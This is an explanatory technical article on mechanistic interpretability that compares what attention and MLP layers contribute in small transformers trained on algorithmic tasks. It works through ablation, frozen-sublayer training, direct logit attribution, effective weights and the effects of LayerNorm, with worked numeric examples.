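# Separating what attention layers and MLP layers contribute in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks

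## What attention and MLP layers do, and three ways to ask what each contributes

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and, at each position, scores every symbol that could come next. Large language models are transformers, and so are the single-layer models, small enough to train on a laptop, that researchers teach to add numbers, reverse a list or count how often a symbol occurs. Both alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, transform the information at each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs, need to work out what each kind of layer contributes in a given trained model.

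Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that attention primarily routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. The qualifiers "primarily" and "often" are needed. In a small model, one can check what each layer type does, and the results do not always support the usual short answer that attention routes and the MLP transforms.

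### The parts of a one-layer transformer

The input is a list of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, such as the digits 0 to 3 and a start token that opens every sequence. An embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and components interact only by reading from it and adding to it.

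A transformer layer usually holds two sublayers, one attention layer and one MLP. With h for the residual stream as it enters, the layer computes

h' = h + Attn(h)

h'' = h' + MLP(h')

An unembedding matrix W_U then maps h'' at each position to logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Many models also rescale the stream before each sublayer and before the unembedding. The equations here omit that step, as many small models do.

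An attention layer consists of one or more heads, which work in parallel and add up their outputs. For positions i and j a head computes the score

s_ij = (W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j) / √d_head

where W_Q and W_K are learned "query" and "key" matrices and d_head is the length of the vectors they produce. Softmax turns the scores for position i into weights A_ij that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern: they say how strongly position i reads from each position j. In a model that predicts the next token, a causal mask excludes every j later than i, since otherwise the model could read off the very token it has to predict. The head's output at position i is

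Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V h_j

with a "value" matrix W_V and an "output" matrix W_O.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a head splits into two parts that can be studied separately. The QK circuit, the product of W_Q and W_K, determines where the head reads. The OV circuit, the product W_O W_V, determines what it copies from there. Multiplying each circuit out with the embedding and unembedding gives a table with one row and one column per token. This table has 2.5 billion entries for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but only 25 for a vocabulary of five, which is small enough to inspect directly.

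The MLP is a linear map, a nonlinearity and a second linear map. For the vector x at a single position, leaving out constant terms,

MLP(x) = W_out ReLU(W_in x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W_in defines one neuron. The same function runs at every position, and at each position it has access to that position's vector and nothing else.

### What the architecture settles and what it leaves open

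These equations imply that only attention moves information between positions in any transformer of this kind, however it is trained. If a task requires combining two numbers at different positions, attention has to bring them together. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) built this rule into RASP, a small programming language that mirrors the architecture. RASP's "select" and "aggregate" operations represent attention, and its elementwise operations represent the MLP. Only aggregation can bring a value from one position to another.

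*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) includes a comparison model without attention, whose MLP receives the embeddings of the two operands concatenated into one vector. This model did as well as the transformer and generalised sooner. Attention is therefore not needed for that task when the input format already brings the operands together.

Attention can compute as well as move information between positions, so the MLP doesn't have to do all the computing. Attention is nonlinear in its inputs because the weights A_ij depend on the tokens. Elhage and colleagues show with a thought experiment that if you record the attention patterns in one run and hold them fixed in a second, the logits of an attention-only model become a linear function of the tokens, so all of the model's nonlinearity is in the patterns. Even a head with a fixed pattern can transform the information it moves, since its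 OV circuit can map each token to a different one.

*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that two attention layers with linear maps and no MLP can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a bounded domain. The construction spaces candidate output values evenly over the target range and uses softmax to pick the one nearest the desired output, which lets attention imitate ReLU. It first extends the sequence to make room for these candidates, which ordinary small models aren't built to do. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) reduces the requirement to one layer with one head. Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Still, their results mean that we can't infer how a model divides work between attention and MLP layers from its architecture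 alone.

The MLP's contribution is also hard to isolate because its input, h', already contains whatever attention wrote. When the MLP produces the right answer from a digit that attention fetched, the answer depends on both layers, and no way of dividing credit between them removes that dependence.

### A running example: reverse and add one

Algorithmic tasks suit this kind of work because the right answer is known for every input and there are few enough inputs to run them all. In an example from the tutorial *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability*, the task is to reverse a sequence of digits between 0 and 3, then add one to each, modulo 4 (so 3 becomes 0). The input 3 0 2 1 reversed is 1 2 0 3, and adding one gives 2 3 1 0. The tutorial uses eight digits, which makes 65,536 possible inputs, but four digits are enough to see how a solution works.

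The model receives the start token, the four input digits and then the output digits so far, and at each position it predicts the next token. The start token is at position 0 and the input digits are at positions 1 to 4, so the model predicts the first output digit at position 4, where the last input digit is.

| Position | Token there | Position to read | Digit fetched | Digit to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
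| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The two position numbers always add up to 8, so the QK circuit only has to encode that rule. If the score is 10 when i + j = 8 and 0 otherwise, then at position 7, where eight positions are visible, softmax puts e^10 / (e^10 + 7), or about 99.97%, of the weight on the right position. The OV circuit can copy the digit there into four otherwise unused coordinates of the residual stream, one for each possible digit. The MLP needs four neurons, also one for each digit. Neuron 0 responds when the copied digit is 0 and raises the logit of 1. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 respond to their own digits and raise the logits of 2, 3 and 0 respectively. The unembedding reads only the MLP's output. In RASP terms, this is one select, one aggregate and one elementwise operation.

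So attention does the reversing and the MLP adds one, as in the short answer. A second solution is just as easy to write down. It keeps the same QK circuit, but the OV circuit writes the logit of the next digit up instead of copying the digit it found, so the MLP can output zero everywhere. This works because adding one modulo 4 permutes the four tokens, and a linear map can permute vectors. For example, if the four digits are at the corners of a square, adding one is a quarter turn. Because the digits enter as vectors, the task doesn't force the model to use its MLP, contrary to the tutorial's argument that it must because the increment is nonlinear. That argument would hold if the digits entered as numbers on a line, where 3 has to jump back to 0.

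What a head copies through the OV route depends on the position it reads from, not the position it writes to. A single head reading a single position therefore could not, by itself, apply a rule like "add one at odd places and two at even places", because the result depends on both the fetched digit and the destination. The MLP is well suited to combining two pieces of information that have arrived at the same position.

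Training may find neither solution. The tutorial's model has one head, 16 neurons and a residual stream only four numbers wide, and it gets every held-out sequence right. For most output digits, its attention pattern looks like the table above. The first output, for example, puts 95% of its weight on the last input digit. But in the pattern printed for one sample, only about 0.2% of the fifth output digit's weight falls on any of the eight input digits, so the head is not simply fetching the mirrored digit there. Attention must still carry the right digit, since nothing else could, either through that small weight or through the way the attention weights vary with the digit.

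Other evidence is mixed. Weiss and colleagues compared their hand-written programs with transformers trained on the same tasks. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that for reversal, the attention matched only in part. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead extracted programs from trained models. They often recovered a short, readable program from small transformers that also handled inputs longer than those in training, but the extraction failed for those that did not. A hand-written solution is best treated as a hypothesis about the trained model, with a fair chance of being wrong.

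### Three questions about contribution

"What does attention contribute?" can mean at least three things, and the two hand solutions are enough to pull them apart.

It can mean: how much does the sublayer write directly to the output? The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logits of a one-layer model split exactly into

W_U h + W_U Attn(h) + W_U MLP(h')

The middle term is attention's direct contribution, and the last term is the MLP's. In the first hand-built solution, attention's term is zero because attention writes only to coordinates that the unembedding doesn't use. In the second, attention's term makes up the whole sum.

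Or it can mean: what does the trained model lose without the sublayer? Researchers answer this by ablation, which replaces the sublayer's output with zero or some other stand-in. Set the attention output to zero and the logits lose

W_U Attn(h) + W_U [MLP(h + Attn(h)) − MLP(h)]

This total effect is the direct contribution plus a second term for the resulting change in the MLP's output. In the first hand solution, the second term accounts for the whole answer. The MLP of a one-layer model has no second term because no layer comes after it, so its direct contribution equals the loss in logits.

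In deeper models the two measures can differ greatly. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, computed both for every layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters. For most prompts and layers, ablation showed the smaller effect. They had expected it to show the larger one, since ablation removes a layer's own contribution and may also break the layers that depend on it. But when they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution and partly compensated for the one removed.

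The third meaning is whether a network could learn the task without the sublayer, which is more a question about the task than about the model. In the running example, the second hand-constructed solution shows that the MLP isn't needed in principle. Attention is needed for every output digit except the first, whose source is already at the position where the model makes the prediction. Testing this in practice requires training a model without the sublayer, and the result may differ from what ablation shows in a full model.

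*Sparsity Moves Computation* (Smithline and Mascioli, 2026) applies all three methods to the same task. Its one-layer models add 7 to a three-digit number, written with the ones digit first, and produce four output digits. With an ordinary MLP, the model reaches 100% accuracy. Attention supplies about 40% of the correct logit, so by the direct measure the MLP contributes somewhat more. Setting the attention output to zero leaves 32.3% of the output digits correct, while setting the MLP output to zero leaves 11.9%. Yet models still learn the task to 100% accuracy when either the attention or the MLP is frozen at random values throughout training.

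The 32.3% is probably not evidence of remaining skill. Only seven of the 1,000 inputs (993 to 999) produce a fourth digit other than 0, so a model that always wrote 0 there and guessed each of the other three digits with a one in ten chance of being right would score (99.3 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4, which is 32.3%. Smithline and Mascioli warn that the high score on the fourth digit may partly reflect this imbalance. The tutorial's ablation scores also need a suitable guessing baseline. Its model scores 17.67% without the MLP and 29.19% without attention, although the text wrongly calls the loss of attention more severe. Guessing would not score 25% on its held-out set, even though there are four possible digits, because the published code takes the held-out sequences from the end of an ordered list. Every one of them therefore begins with 3 followed by 2 or 3, and the last output digit is always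 0. This makes it hard to tell from either score how far the model's performance has fallen.

Freezing a sublayer also restricts the network less than removing it. Random attention still moves information about the digits between positions, and the rest of the network can learn to decode the mixture. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci et al., 2025) tests an extreme case, a transformer whose attention pattern is a fixed random matrix, the same for every input. It reached 100% on ten-digit addition and on modular addition. On a retrieval task, where the model has to find the value for a given key among up to 30 pairs, it scored 11%, against 100% for a standard transformer. In the addition tasks, the operands are always in the same positions, so any fixed mixture that keeps them distinguishable is enough. In the retrieval task, the key can be anywhere, so the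 attention pattern has to change with the input to read from the right position.

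## Building the model and training restricted versions of it

Small models take little compute to train, so an analyst can usually design one for the purpose instead of using an existing one. Its depth, tokens and training setup affect which of the later methods will work.

### Choices before training

Depth is the most important choice when building the model. In a one-layer model, the logits split exactly into the parts described above, and no later layer can compensate for a missing sublayer, but some tasks need more than one layer. A two-layer model solved the retrieval task of Dong and colleagues by having each token attend to the previous one in the first layer, so that every value's position also contained information about its key. The second layer could then match the queried key at the end of the input to the right value. Memorization doesn't need the extra layer. *What Can Transformer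 Learn with Varying Depth?* (2024) proves that one attention layer with enough heads can memorize a whole dataset of labelled sequences.

Before analysing a model, one should check whether the next smaller model can also do the task. If it can, the larger model may contain parts that do nothing useful, or may spread a simple computation over several places. "Smaller" means first having fewer layers, then having no normalization, no MLP or no attention. Width matters less, since a wide one-layer model is usually easier to interpret than a narrow three-layer one.

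A model with a single head has only one attention pattern to explain. But a head passes every token it attends to through the same OV circuit and adds up the results. If it attends to two operands with equal weight, its output is the same for 5 − 3 as for 3 − 5. Unequal attention weights or a second head let the model distinguish the two.

The MLP's design can change how the attention and MLP sublayers divide the work. Smithline and Mascioli also trained a version of their add-7 model with a mixture of experts, which divides the MLP's 256 neurons into four groups and sends each token through only one group. With the MLP's output set to zero, this version got 44.3% of the output digits right, compared with 11.9% for the ordinary version. Both score 100% when intact, so comparing their intact accuracy would not show this difference.

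Layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the entries from each vector in the residual stream and divides the result by their standard deviation. This makes deep models easier to train, but it prevents an exact split of the logits because the standard deviation depends on everything that attention and the MLP have written. An analyst can still split the logits by holding the standard deviation at its recorded value, but this misses any effect a sublayer has by changing the scale. One-layer models on small tasks often don't need normalization, and Smithline and Mascioli left it out of their main models.

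Leaving out biases, the constants that a linear map adds to its output, removes a few more terms but doesn't remove constants altogether. If the answer position always holds an = token, the vector there starts out the same for every input and can act as a bias for the neurons.

Positions are easiest to analyse when the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Each attention score in the first layer then splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. For reversing a list, the position-with-position part can encode the whole rule. Many language models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that scores depend on the distance between two tokens. This suits a rule like "read the previous token" better than it suits reversal, where the distance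 to the source is different for each output digit.

A start token gives an attention head a harmless position to attend to when no other position is useful, since the head's attention weight has to go somewhere. However, it adds another token whose behaviour needs explaining, and in counting tasks it can change the method a small model uses.

A separator between input and output also helps. The reversal example had none, so the model predicted the first output digit at the position of its source digit and didn't need attention for it. With a separator at position 5, the source digit always comes before the position where the model predicts its copy, so every output digit needs attention in the same way. These two position numbers then add up to 9 instead of 8.

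The analyst also has to choose which positions to score. If the input digits are random, no model can predict them, so including them in the training loss teaches it nothing useful. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train only on the output part of each sequence. Smithline and Mascioli also exclude end markers and padding from their accuracy figures, because these are trivial to predict and would inflate the score. Accuracy per digit shows partial success, but it can be high even when the model rarely gets a whole answer right. For a copying task, Teney and colleagues therefore count only completely correct sequences.

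Training several copies from different random starting weights is worthwhile because the results of a single run could easily be misleading. Teney and colleagues found large differences in accuracy and learning speed between copies of the same standard transformer on some algorithmic tasks.

### Six ways to restrict the model

Two of the restrictions each remove one type of sublayer, leaving an attention-only or an MLP-only model. For an MLP-only model, the analyst has to bring the inputs together beforehand, as in the multiplication model described above, so the input format changes as well as the architecture.

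Constant attention is a milder restriction in which each position attends equally to all positions visible to it, while the OV circuit still learns what to copy. A model restricted this way can still learn modular addition, so that task doesn't require selective attention.

The remaining restrictions freeze some weights at their random initial values. Training can still change the attention pattern when the query and key weights are frozen. The score between positions i and j depends on W_Q h_i and W_K h_j, and training can change the vectors h_i and h_j through the embeddings and earlier layers. The model can therefore learn vectors that produce useful scores when multiplied by the random matrices. When the MLP is frozen, its neurons compute random functions of their input, and the rest of the model learns to use them.

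Random fixed mixing, described above, is stricter than freezing queries and keys. In MixiT, Dong and colleagues' version, each head has its own fixed random matrix of attention weights. The weights for each position sum to one as usual, though some can be negative. The value matrices, MLPs and embeddings all train normally. MixiT has no queries or keys to rotate, so it uses learned position vectors, while the other models in the comparison use rotary embeddings. It therefore differs from them in how it encodes position as well as in how it mixes information between positions.

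### What models with frozen parts can learn

Dong and colleagues trained a standard transformer and three restricted versions on several tasks, searching for good settings for each task. One of the tasks, k-hop induction, chains several retrievals. In the sequence a d c a d a, the model starts from the last a and finds that the previous a was followed by d. It then finds that the d before that one was followed by c, which is the answer after two hops. The experiment used up to 16 hops and models with five layers. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last row. A dash means the main comparison has no figure.

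| Task | Standard | Frozen MLP | Frozen queries and keys | Random fixed mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit addition | 98.58 | – | 100 | 100 |
| Modular addition (modulo 599) | 100 | – | 100 | 100 |
| Retrieval, up to 30 pairs | 100 | 100 | 97.01 | 11.24 |
| k-hop induction | 99.99 | 99.89 | 96.73 | 48.58 |
| Memorization, small models | 100 | 19 | 69 | 67 |
| Bits memorized per trainable parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

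The perfect addition scores for random mixing depended on the model's size. MixiT reached only 34.70% on ten-digit addition with 16 heads, while the configuration that reached 100% had 64 heads and eight layers. Each head mixes the positions differently, so more heads give the MLPs more mixtures to work with. An analyst who had tried only 16 heads might have concluded that addition requires learned attention.

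On retrieval, 11.24% is no better than picking a random value from the sequence and ignoring the key, which would be right about 13% of the time because the number of pairs varies evenly from 1 to 30. The model with frozen queries and keys scored 97.01%, so random query and key weights can produce the input-dependent pattern that retrieval needs.

Dong and colleagues argue that MixiT cannot form the circuit for retrieval because fixed mixing is linear in the vectors it combines. But only the mixing step is linear, and a large enough MLP could in principle compute the answer from the mixture if it still distinguishes every possible input, at least for sequences of limited length. The low score is therefore better read as evidence about what a model of this size learns in training.

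Memorization shows the opposite pattern. The models had to learn 512² = 262,144 random key-value pairs. Each value is one of 512 numbers, or 9 bits, for a total of about 2.36 million bits. Freezing the MLP cut accuracy to 19%. It also halved the number of trainable parameters, from 790,400 to 394,880, but that explains only part of the loss, since storage per trainable parameter also fell, from 2.98 bits to 1.13. (The paper's text attributes the 1.13 to the model with frozen queries and keys, but dividing the bits by the parameters confirms the table, which attributes it to the model with the frozen MLP.) The standard model memorized every pair, so its capacity may be higher than 2.98 bits per parameter.

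Attention also matters for memorization. Freezing the queries and keys removed only 8% of the trainable parameters but cut accuracy to 69%. The difference disappeared in larger models, where the standard model, the one with frozen queries and keys, and MixiT all memorized 100%. To see what a sublayer adds, the analyst therefore has to use a model small enough that the task is hard for it.

In an earlier experiment that froze even more of the model, Zhong and Andreas (2024, *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*) left both the attention layers and the MLPs at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding. With two layers and a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide, these random transformers reached 100% accuracy on modular addition, ten-digit addition, retrieval and checking whether parentheses balance. They needed a wide residual stream to do this.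 At width 16, the random transformer scored 1.3% on modular addition, whereas a fully trained one scored 97.2%.

Zhong and Andreas attribute the success to what they call subspace selection. A wide random network computes many functions of its input, and training finds an encoding of the tokens that keeps the computation within a few dimensions where the network already does something useful. For modular addition, the learned embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained models. Both the embedding and the unembedding had to be trained. When only the unembedding was trained, accuracy on modular addition was 47.9% on the training examples and 0.4% on new ones. Random transformers were poor at memorizing arbitrary pairs, with 4.53% accuracy compared with 80.54% for a fully trained model of the same width.

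The random transformer solves retrieval with almost all of its parameters frozen, while MixiT fails at it even though its MLPs and value matrices are fully trainable. This is probably because the random transformer's attention pattern still depends on the input.

A deep model with frozen parts can fail because of how its weights were initialized, even when the task doesn't need the frozen parts. Dong and colleagues found that a random transformer with two layers got 100% on ten-digit addition, but one with eight layers got 23.53%. As random layers are added, the vectors for different tokens become more alike. MixiT's design prevents this, and its accuracy stayed at 100% with as many as 16 layers.

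### How far one sublayer can replace the other

The universal approximation theorems mentioned earlier imply that attention can do an MLP's work. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, show how to do it neuron by neuron. Let x be the input to a neuron, that is, the dot product of its input weights with the vector at its position. Now take a head that can read only two positions, its own and that of an extra token with a constant vector. Give its own position a score of 0 and the extra token a score of −x. Softmax then puts a weight of 1 / (1 + e^−x) on the head's own position. If the head copies x from there and nothing from the extra token, its output is

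x / (1 + e^−x)

This is SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. For x = 2 it gives about 1.76, and for x = −2 about −0.24. Scaling the input up and the output down brings it as close to ReLU as one likes. The head's output matrix can then write the result in the same direction the neuron would.

The construction needs one head for each neuron, so replacing an MLP with 256 neurons takes 256 heads. It also needs an unusual attention mask. Huben and Morris prove that the query and key weights can imitate this mask almost perfectly, but they warn that such a model would train poorly. The construction still matters for interpreting trained models, because a head that divides its attention between its own position and the start token may look inactive but could be computing a nonlinear function.

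Attention can also store associations. In *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2024) prove that one attention layer with H heads of dimension d_head, in a residual stream of width d, can memorize at least H × d_head + d associations between an input sequence and the next token. With 20 heads of dimension 10 and a stream of width 10, the bound is 210. Their test task had 2,500 associations, one for each ordered pair of 50 tokens, and accuracy grew much faster with model size than the bound does. Attention-only models also did better than models with one head and an MLP that had the same number of parameters. Dana and colleagues attribute this to MLPs being harder to train, but expect MLPs to store more once training is long enough.

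This seems to conflict with the sharp fall in memorization when Dong and colleagues froze the MLP, but the two experiments allocate parameters differently. Dana and colleagues gave their attention-only models extra heads to make up for the missing MLP, while freezing the MLP leaves attention at its original size. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) supports this explanation, proving that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact in a synthetic dataset if either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Where a model stores its facts may therefore depend largely on how its parameters are divided between attention and MLP layers.

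Experiments with the nonlinearities suggest that the sublayers are less interchangeable in practice. Teney and colleagues replaced the MLP's activation function and attention's softmax with adjustable functions made of straight segments. They tuned these functions for one task at a time, then fixed them and trained new models from scratch. Models with tuned functions learned four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic two to three times faster than standard transformers. Most of the gain came from the MLP's function, but the replacement for softmax was hard to optimize, so this doesn't prove that attention's nonlinearity matters less. Many of the tuned functions also did worse than the standard design on other tasks. So a restricted model that fails with ReLU might succeed with another activation function.

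### From the restricted model to the full one

When a restricted model succeeds, the task can be learned without the components the analyst removed, or without training the ones the analyst froze. Failure is weaker evidence that the task can't be learned under the restriction, because a larger model, a better initialization or longer training might succeed.

The full model also has to be well trained, because a frozen model that matches a poorly trained one is weak evidence about the task. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) reports that freezing the attention weights at random values made little difference on all but one of its classification tasks, and improved accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-10. The paper's explanation is that the full models, trained from labels alone, had learned to make little use of attention.

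Even if a restricted model learns the task, the full model may solve it differently. Smithline and Mascioli trained models to report how often each token occurs in a sequence of ten. The models learned this with attention frozen at random values, and also with the MLP frozen. But when they trained both sublayers together, setting the MLP's output to zero afterward reduced accuracy to near chance. The full model depended on its trained MLP, even though a model could learn the task without training one.

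## Reading each sublayer's contribution from the weights and activations

Direct logit attribution is the usual starting point for analyzing a trained model without retraining or altering it. It measures each sublayer's direct contribution to the logits and requires one run of the model and a few matrix multiplications.

### Direct logit attribution step by step

As an example, take a one-layer model with a single attention head and no normalization. The model reads two digits from 0 to 3 followed by an = token, and has to output 1 if the digits add up to 4 or more, and 0 otherwise. For the input 3 2 =, the correct output is 1.

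The analyst runs the model on this input and records three vectors at the = position: the embedding (token plus position), the attention output and the MLP output. The analyst then checks that the three add up to the final residual vector, since a mismatch means the recording code has missed something. Multiplying each vector by the unembedding W_U gives that vector's score for every possible output. Finally, the analyst subtracts each vector's score for a wrong output from its score for the correct one.

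| Part | Score for 1 | Score for 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Attention | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| MLP | 5.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Sum | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The subtraction matters because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 3 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and attention does little more than that here. It supplies a third of the raw logit for 1, but only 6% of the gap between the logits for 1 and 0. The MLP supplies 55% of the raw logit and 90% of the gap.

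With more than two possible outputs, the analyst either compares the correct answer with one wrong answer or centres the scores by subtracting from each part's scores their average over all outputs. The choice can change the result. If attention rules out the even digits and the MLP then picks among the odd ones, attention accounts for the difference when the wrong answer is even, and the MLP accounts for it when the wrong answer is odd. Percentages are also awkward when parts have opposite signs. Contributions of 6.0 and −1.0 come to 120% and −20% of the total, so amounts in logits are usually clearer.

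Even with an MLP share of 90%, the model would still get this input right without its MLP, because the embedding and attention favour 1 by 0.5. If 1 and 0 are the only candidates, removing the MLP would lower the probability of the correct answer from about 99% to 62%.

### Why the last writer gets the credit

In this example, the MLP operates at the = position, where all the information about the two digits comes from attention. The MLP therefore depends on attention for that information, even though it gets 90% of the credit and attention gets 6%.

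Unlike the total effect, direct attribution leaves out whatever a sublayer contributes through later sublayers. It is therefore biased towards the MLP in a one-layer model and towards late layers in deeper models.

An early sublayer can also get credit for something that a later one deletes. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so these neurons may remove what they detect from the residual stream. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrates such erasure in a four-layer transformer and shows that it can make direct attribution misleading. Suppose attention adds 2.0 to a logit difference, and the MLP reads this and writes −2.0. The table would show two large contributions, although together they have no effect on the answer. When two parts nearly cancel, the analyst should check whether the second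 depends on the first.

### Effective weights: from token to neuron to logit

To see what the MLP owes to attention, the analyst can trace each neuron's input back to the tokens. Take neuron n at position i, and write x_j for the embedding at position j, w_n for the neuron's row of W_in, and W_OV^h for the product W_O W_V of head h. Before ReLU, the neuron's input is

z_n = w_n · x_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (w_n · W_OV^h x_j)

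The first term reaches the neuron directly along the residual stream. The double sum has one term for each head and each position that the head reads from. Given the attention weights A^h_ij, the formula is linear, so we can multiply the matrices in advance. If we ignore position for now, this gives two kinds of map from tokens to neurons. Multiplying the matrices that come after the ReLU gives a map from neurons to logits.

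| Product | Rows | Columns | What an entry gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_in W_E | neurons | tokens | what the token at the answer position adds to the neuron's input |
| W_in W_OV^h W_E | neurons | tokens | what a token adds to the neuron's input if head h gives it full attention |
| W_U W_out | outputs | neurons | what one unit of the neuron's activation adds to an output's logit |

These products are effective weights. Elhage and colleagues derived them for a one-layer transformer in an appendix, having had little success interpreting the neurons of language models. ReLU prevents the path from token to logit from collapsing into a single matrix, so the analyst has to read the effective weights before and after the ReLU together.

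In the first two products, a row shows how every token affects one neuron, and a column shows which neurons one token drives. In W_U W_out, a column shows which outputs a neuron raises or lowers, and a row shows which neurons support a given output. The columns of W_U W_out need centring, as the logits do, because a neuron that raises all outputs equally doesn't favour any of them.

Suppose one neuron in the example model has entries 0, 2, 4 and 6 for the digits 0 to 3 in the map through the head, and −3 for the = token in the direct map. The head gives half its attention to each of the two digits in the sequence. For the sequence 3 2 =, the neuron's input splits as follows.

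| Route | Source token | Attention weight | Effective weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Head | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Direct | = | none | −3 | −3.0 |
| Sum | | | | 2.0 |

The neuron therefore computes ReLU(a + b − 3) for digits a and b, which is zero unless their sum is at least 4. The = token sets the threshold. If the neuron's column in W_U W_out has 2.75 for output 1 and 0.5 for output 0, an activation of 2.0 produces scores of 5.5 and 1.0. These match the MLP's scores in the first table, so this one neuron can account for the MLP's whole contribution.

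The analyst can now attribute the MLP's contribution to individual tokens. While the neuron is active, its output equals its input, and each unit of input adds 2.75 − 0.5 = 2.25 to the logit difference. The MLP's 4.5 then consists of 6.75 from the digit 3, 4.5 from the digit 2 and −6.75 from the = token. The = token's contribution is the same for every input that activates the neuron, so all the variation in the neuron's activation comes through attention.

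Splitting a neuron's input is exact, but this second split, of its output, holds only while the same neurons stay active. Removing the digit 3's share of the input would leave −1.0 and silence the neuron, reducing its contribution by 4.5 rather than 6.75. For the input 1 2 =, the neuron's input is exactly zero, so the MLP's direct contribution is zero and the answer depends only on the embedding and attention.

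With more heads, the table gets one line for each head and source token. It can then show, for example, that one head brings the first operand to a neuron and another brings the second, with opposite signs. The trained subtraction model in a later worked example needs this kind of table. Elhage and colleagues compare this arrangement, in which a neuron has a separate set of weights for each head, to a convolutional network, in which a neuron has a separate set for each relative position.

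The matrix W_U W_OV^h W_E gives the direct effect of attention head h on each logit for each token it attends to. If the diagonal is strongly positive, the head copies, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. For large vocabularies, Elhage and colleagues summarise the matrix by its eigenvalues, since copying requires positive ones. They found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer attention-only language model copied by this measure, but they warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

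The measure is also of little use for a head that does something other than copying. In the second hand-built solution to the reverse-and-add-one task, the head maps each digit to the next one up. The eigenvalues of that map are 1, i, −1 and −i, which sum to zero even though the head does the whole task. With only four digits, it's better to look at the table.

### Position and attention weights

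With learned position vectors, x_j is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so the maps need extra columns for the positions. These columns come from the same products, with the matrix of position vectors in place of W_E. If the attention weights are the same for every input, the position terms add up to a constant for each neuron, and the analyst can treat that constant as part of the neuron's threshold. Otherwise, the sum varies with the attention weights. Rotary embeddings add no position vector to the residual stream, so the maps have no position columns, and position has an effect only through the attention weights.

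The attention weights are harder to deal with because the effective weights do not include them. Suppose the head in the example attends more to larger digits, with weights of 0.7 for the 3 and 0.3 for the 2. The two digits would then contribute 4.2 and 1.2, and the neuron's input would be 2.4 instead of 2.0, with no change in any effective weight. A large entry may also belong to a token that the head never attends to. Before treating a map as a description of the model, the analyst should list the attention weights at the answer position for every input and check how much they vary. If they vary a lot, some of the computation is in the QK circuit, and the token-to-neuron map explains only part of the model's behavior.

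### What LayerNorm does to the split

Dividing by the standard deviation is the only step of LayerNorm that prevents an exact split. Subtracting the mean is linear, and the analyst can fold the learned scaling and bias into the next weight matrix.

Direct logit attribution can miss part of a sublayer's effect when it holds the standard deviation at its recorded value. Suppose the parts add up to a logit difference of 10.0 before normalization, and dividing by a standard deviation of 2 leaves 5.0. Suppose also that half of the variance comes from an attention output that favours neither answer. With the standard deviation held fixed, the method attributes none of the difference to attention. But if the analyst subtracts attention's output and recomputes the standard deviation, it falls to about 1.41 and the difference rises to about 7.1. Attention was therefore lowering the difference by about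 2.1, solely by making the vector longer.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in direct logit attribution on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For each attention head, they compared the attribution with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and normalized again. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. They used the correct token's raw logit, so the error for a logit difference may differ.

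They then removed LayerNorm from the trained model by replacing the standard deviation with a fixed average in one place at a time and fine-tuning between replacements. After 300 training steps, the loss was 0.07 higher than that of a control model with the same amount of fine-tuning, and the attribution error was zero.

Some neurons appear to affect the output only by changing the LayerNorm scale. Baroni and colleagues studied three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium, which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. After centring, their measured contributions would be almost zero. But the model's loss rose when the researchers replaced any one of them with its average value. The same replacement had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, which fits the idea that these neurons make the model's predictions less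 confident by enlarging the vector that LayerNorm divides.

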